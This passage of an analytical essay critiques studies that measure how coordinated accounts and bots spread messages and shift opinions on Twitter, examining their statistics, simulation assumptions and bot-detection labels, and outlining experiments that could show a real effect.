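The first two differences are clear, but the third, which concerns influence, is weak. Across 50,000 random resamples of the data, the average for coordinated accounts ranged from 0.37 to 1.53, so the gap of 0.08 is smaller than the uncertainty. The researchers call the gap statistically significant, but they appear to have run the test on the 50,000 averages, which would make almost any difference significant. Accounts that retweet early also have more time to collect descendants, whether or not they are persuasive.

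Cinelli and colleagues' best-known finding is that links between coordinated and ordinary accounts rose to about half of all links as the coordinated share of a cascade grew, then levelled off. They conclude that adding coordinated accounts beyond half of a cascade brings no further benefit, and that using small groups is a more efficient tactic.

Much of this pattern would appear if coordination had no effect on who retweeted whom. If a share x of the accounts is coordinated and links ignore the difference, the expected share of mixed links is 2x(1 − x), which peaks at exactly half. The researchers' fitted curve, 0.578 × (1 − e^(−3.1x)), is close to this over most of its range:

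| Coordinated share of the cascade | Mixed links, fitted curve | Mixed links expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 18% |
| 25% | 31% | 38% |
| 50% | 46% | 50% |
| 75% | 52% | 38% |

The curve departs from chance at the end, probably because none of the accounts that wrote the original tweets was coordinated. Every coordinated account that retweets directly from one of them adds a mixed link, so these links remain common even when most accounts are coordinated. The researchers used randomised data to check other results, but not this one.

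A mixed link can also run in either direction. A coordinated account retweeting an ordinary person shows only that the account is amplifying messages. If an ordinary person retweets a message after seeing a coordinated account's retweet, the coordinated account may have helped spread it. The published count combines the two, so it can't show how many people a campaign reached.

The team also measured how much of each cascade would be cut off from the post's author if the coordinated accounts were missing. In one cascade of 911 accounts, 82 per cent would be cut off. Results varied widely across the dataset, and cascades rarely depended on the positions coordinated accounts held. The 82 per cent is an upper estimate of their effect, because some of the people cut off would have come across the post another way.

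### How well placed the coordinated accounts were

Di Marco and colleagues reused these cascades to ask how close the coordinated accounts came to the best possible result. They define influence as the number of ordinary accounts that retweeted directly from a coordinated one. For a cascade with k coordinated accounts, they calculate

ρ = observed influence / highest influence that any k positions could give

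The algorithm finds the highest value by starting at the ends of the branches and working towards the author. At each account, it stores the highest total that account's branch can reach with each possible number of coordinated accounts, both when the account is coordinated and when it isn't. It can then combine branches without checking every arrangement.

In the 4,116 British cascades large enough to analyse, ρ was often high in the smaller ones but settled around 10 per cent in the larger ones. The researchers conclude that coordinated accounts were generally inefficient.

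The bound is too high for this purpose, because the best arrangement may include the author's own position. No coordinated account could occupy that position, since Cinelli and colleagues excluded posts by coordinated authors. Suppose that 100 people retweet a post, 80 of them directly from the author, and that Dan, the only coordinated account, passes it on to eight others. The best position is the author's, so Dan scores 8/80, or 10 per cent, even if he passed the post to more people than any other retweeter did. A bound restricted to retweeters would be a fairer test.

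### Simulated spread in state operations

For state-backed operations, Di Marco and colleagues had retweet networks instead of cascades, so they simulated the spread with the independent cascade model:

1. The operation's accounts start as active.
2. Each newly active account gets one chance to activate each account that had retweeted it, with a probability of 0.3.
3. The process stops when a round activates nobody new.

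They ran this 20 times on each of 16 networks. For comparison, they also started from the same number of randomly chosen accounts, and from the same number of accounts with the highest core numbers, which measure how deeply an account is embedded in the network. Random starting points usually did worst. The operation's accounts did better than the deeply embedded ones in most of the Iranian networks and in Ecuador, and also did well in Cuba. They generally did worse in the Russian, Chinese and Thai networks. The number of accounts in an operation did not explain the variation (correlation 0.14, p = 0.61).

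The simulation uses the same transmission probability for every edge. If Cara retweets a third of Ana's posts and Eve retweets one in a thousand, the simulation still gives each of them a 30 per cent chance of passing on the next one. Di Marco and colleagues chose this to isolate the effect of network position. They got similar results with probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9, but every edge had the same probability in each run, so they did not test what happens when some ties are much stronger than others.

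The model also assumes that messages can travel along chains of edges. If Ben once retweeted Ana and Cara once retweeted a post that Ben wrote, a simulated message can pass from Ana to Cara through Ben, although Ben may never have shown Cara any of Ana's posts. An account that only retweets has no edges along which to activate anyone, so a campaign made up entirely of such accounts would spread nothing in the simulation, even if its retweets had reached millions.

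The comparison between operations also has problems, partly because the control accounts' histories are incomplete. In the United Arab Emirates network, 2,148 of the 5,875 accounts belonged to the operation, and accounts can look central in such a network but be marginal on Twitter as a whole. Being deeply embedded in the network may also be a poor benchmark, because a heavy retweeter with a high core number may activate nobody.

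The researchers also turned each network into a single cascade-like tree and found that most operations came close to the best possible placement. They take this as a sign that their two methods agree, but both methods used the same networks, so any bias in the collection would affect both. Operation accounts could also be authors in these trees, unlike in the British cascades, and this may explain part of the contrast with Britain. The researchers reasonably describe the simulated results as "estimates of structural diffusion potential".

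### Removing bots from a model of opinion

Guenon des Mesnards and colleagues tried to estimate how far bots shift opinions. Their measure, generalized harmonic influence centrality, uses the follower network and gives each account an opinion between 0 and 1. Users with extreme opinions (below 0.1 or above 0.9) and bots are "stubborn" and never change. Everyone else settles at the average opinion of the accounts they follow, weighted by how much each one posts:

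θᵢ = Σ λⱼθⱼ / Σ λⱼ

Here θⱼ is the opinion of account j, λⱼ is its posting rate, and the sums cover the accounts that i follows. The researchers calculate everyone's opinion with the bots in the network, remove the bots, and calculate again. The average difference is the bots' estimated impact.

Suppose Eve follows a partisan with opinion 0 who posted 10 times and a bot with opinion 1 that posted 30 times. Her opinion is 30/40, or 0.75, but it would be 0 without the bot.

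In the data on the 2016 American election, 396 bots moved the average opinion from 0.58 to 0.43, where 1 is fully pro-Trump. Most of the bots supported Trump, but the shift went against him because his opponents' bots posted more. In the Brexit debate, 5,854 bots had almost no effect, while in the yellow-vest debate, 4,874 bots produced a large shift in favour of the protests.

These figures depend on the assumption that a person's opinion moves in proportion to the number of posts they receive. When the researchers gave every account the same posting rate, the American bots moved the average in the opposite direction, from 0.23 to 0.25. The same change also lowered the average without bots from 0.58 to 0.23, more than twice as far as the bots had moved it under the original assumption.

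The bot labels add to the problem because, as in the impeachment study, they came from the Ising detector, which flags accounts that retweet a lot. The model gives the greatest weight to accounts that post a lot, so it will tend to assign high influence to the flagged accounts, whether they are programs or committed activists.

The researchers compared the opinions the model calculated for users with those expressed in the users' tweets and found correlations of 0.43 in the American data and 0.78 in the other two debates. These correlations are good evidence that people's opinions resemble those of the accounts they follow. But people choose to follow accounts they already agree with, which would produce the same correlation without anyone changing their mind.

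### What evidence of an effect would require

To tell whether amplifying accounts spread messages further, researchers would first need to know who saw the posts. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, linked surveys of 1,496 American Twitter users to the posts in their timelines before the 2016 election. By election day, 75 to 80 per cent of the exposure to foreign influence campaigns came through retweets, mostly by ordinary accounts that the respondents followed. So people outside the operations did much of the distribution, though the data don't show what prompted them to retweet.

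In the final month, respondents received an average of about four posts a day from the Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the Russian campaign and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. However, 1 per cent of respondents, or about 15 people, accounted for 70 per cent of that exposure. The study counted someone as exposed if a post could have appeared in their timeline, whether or not they read it.

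With a platform's logs, researchers could trace which posts each person saw, which account's retweet brought each post to them, and what retweet count was displayed. To show that amplification made messages spread further, they would also need a comparison with similar people or posts that received no amplification.

A mass suspension can help test whether amplifying accounts spread messages further. *Promoting and countering misinformation during Australia's 2019-2020 bushfires* cites a study which found that, among European politicians, the radical right lost the most followers when Twitter removed bots in July 2018. Researchers could use the same event to compare users who lost many amplifiers with similar users who lost few, and check whether the remaining accounts retweeted the first group less afterwards.

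Random assignment would be more convincing. An experimenter could buy retweets for randomly chosen posts and then count only other people's retweets. A platform could instead hide suspected accounts' retweets from a random set of users, or leave them out of the ranking for some posts but not others, to find out whether these retweets spread messages by being seen or by affecting the ranking.

Such an experiment would have to be large, because a few posts receive most retweets. Suppose posts get ten genuine retweets on average, with a standard deviation of 50. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting one extra genuine retweet per post, the experimenter would need about 40,000 posts in each group. A platform could easily find that many, but an outside researcher would have to buy retweets for 40,000 posts, which X's rules forbid.
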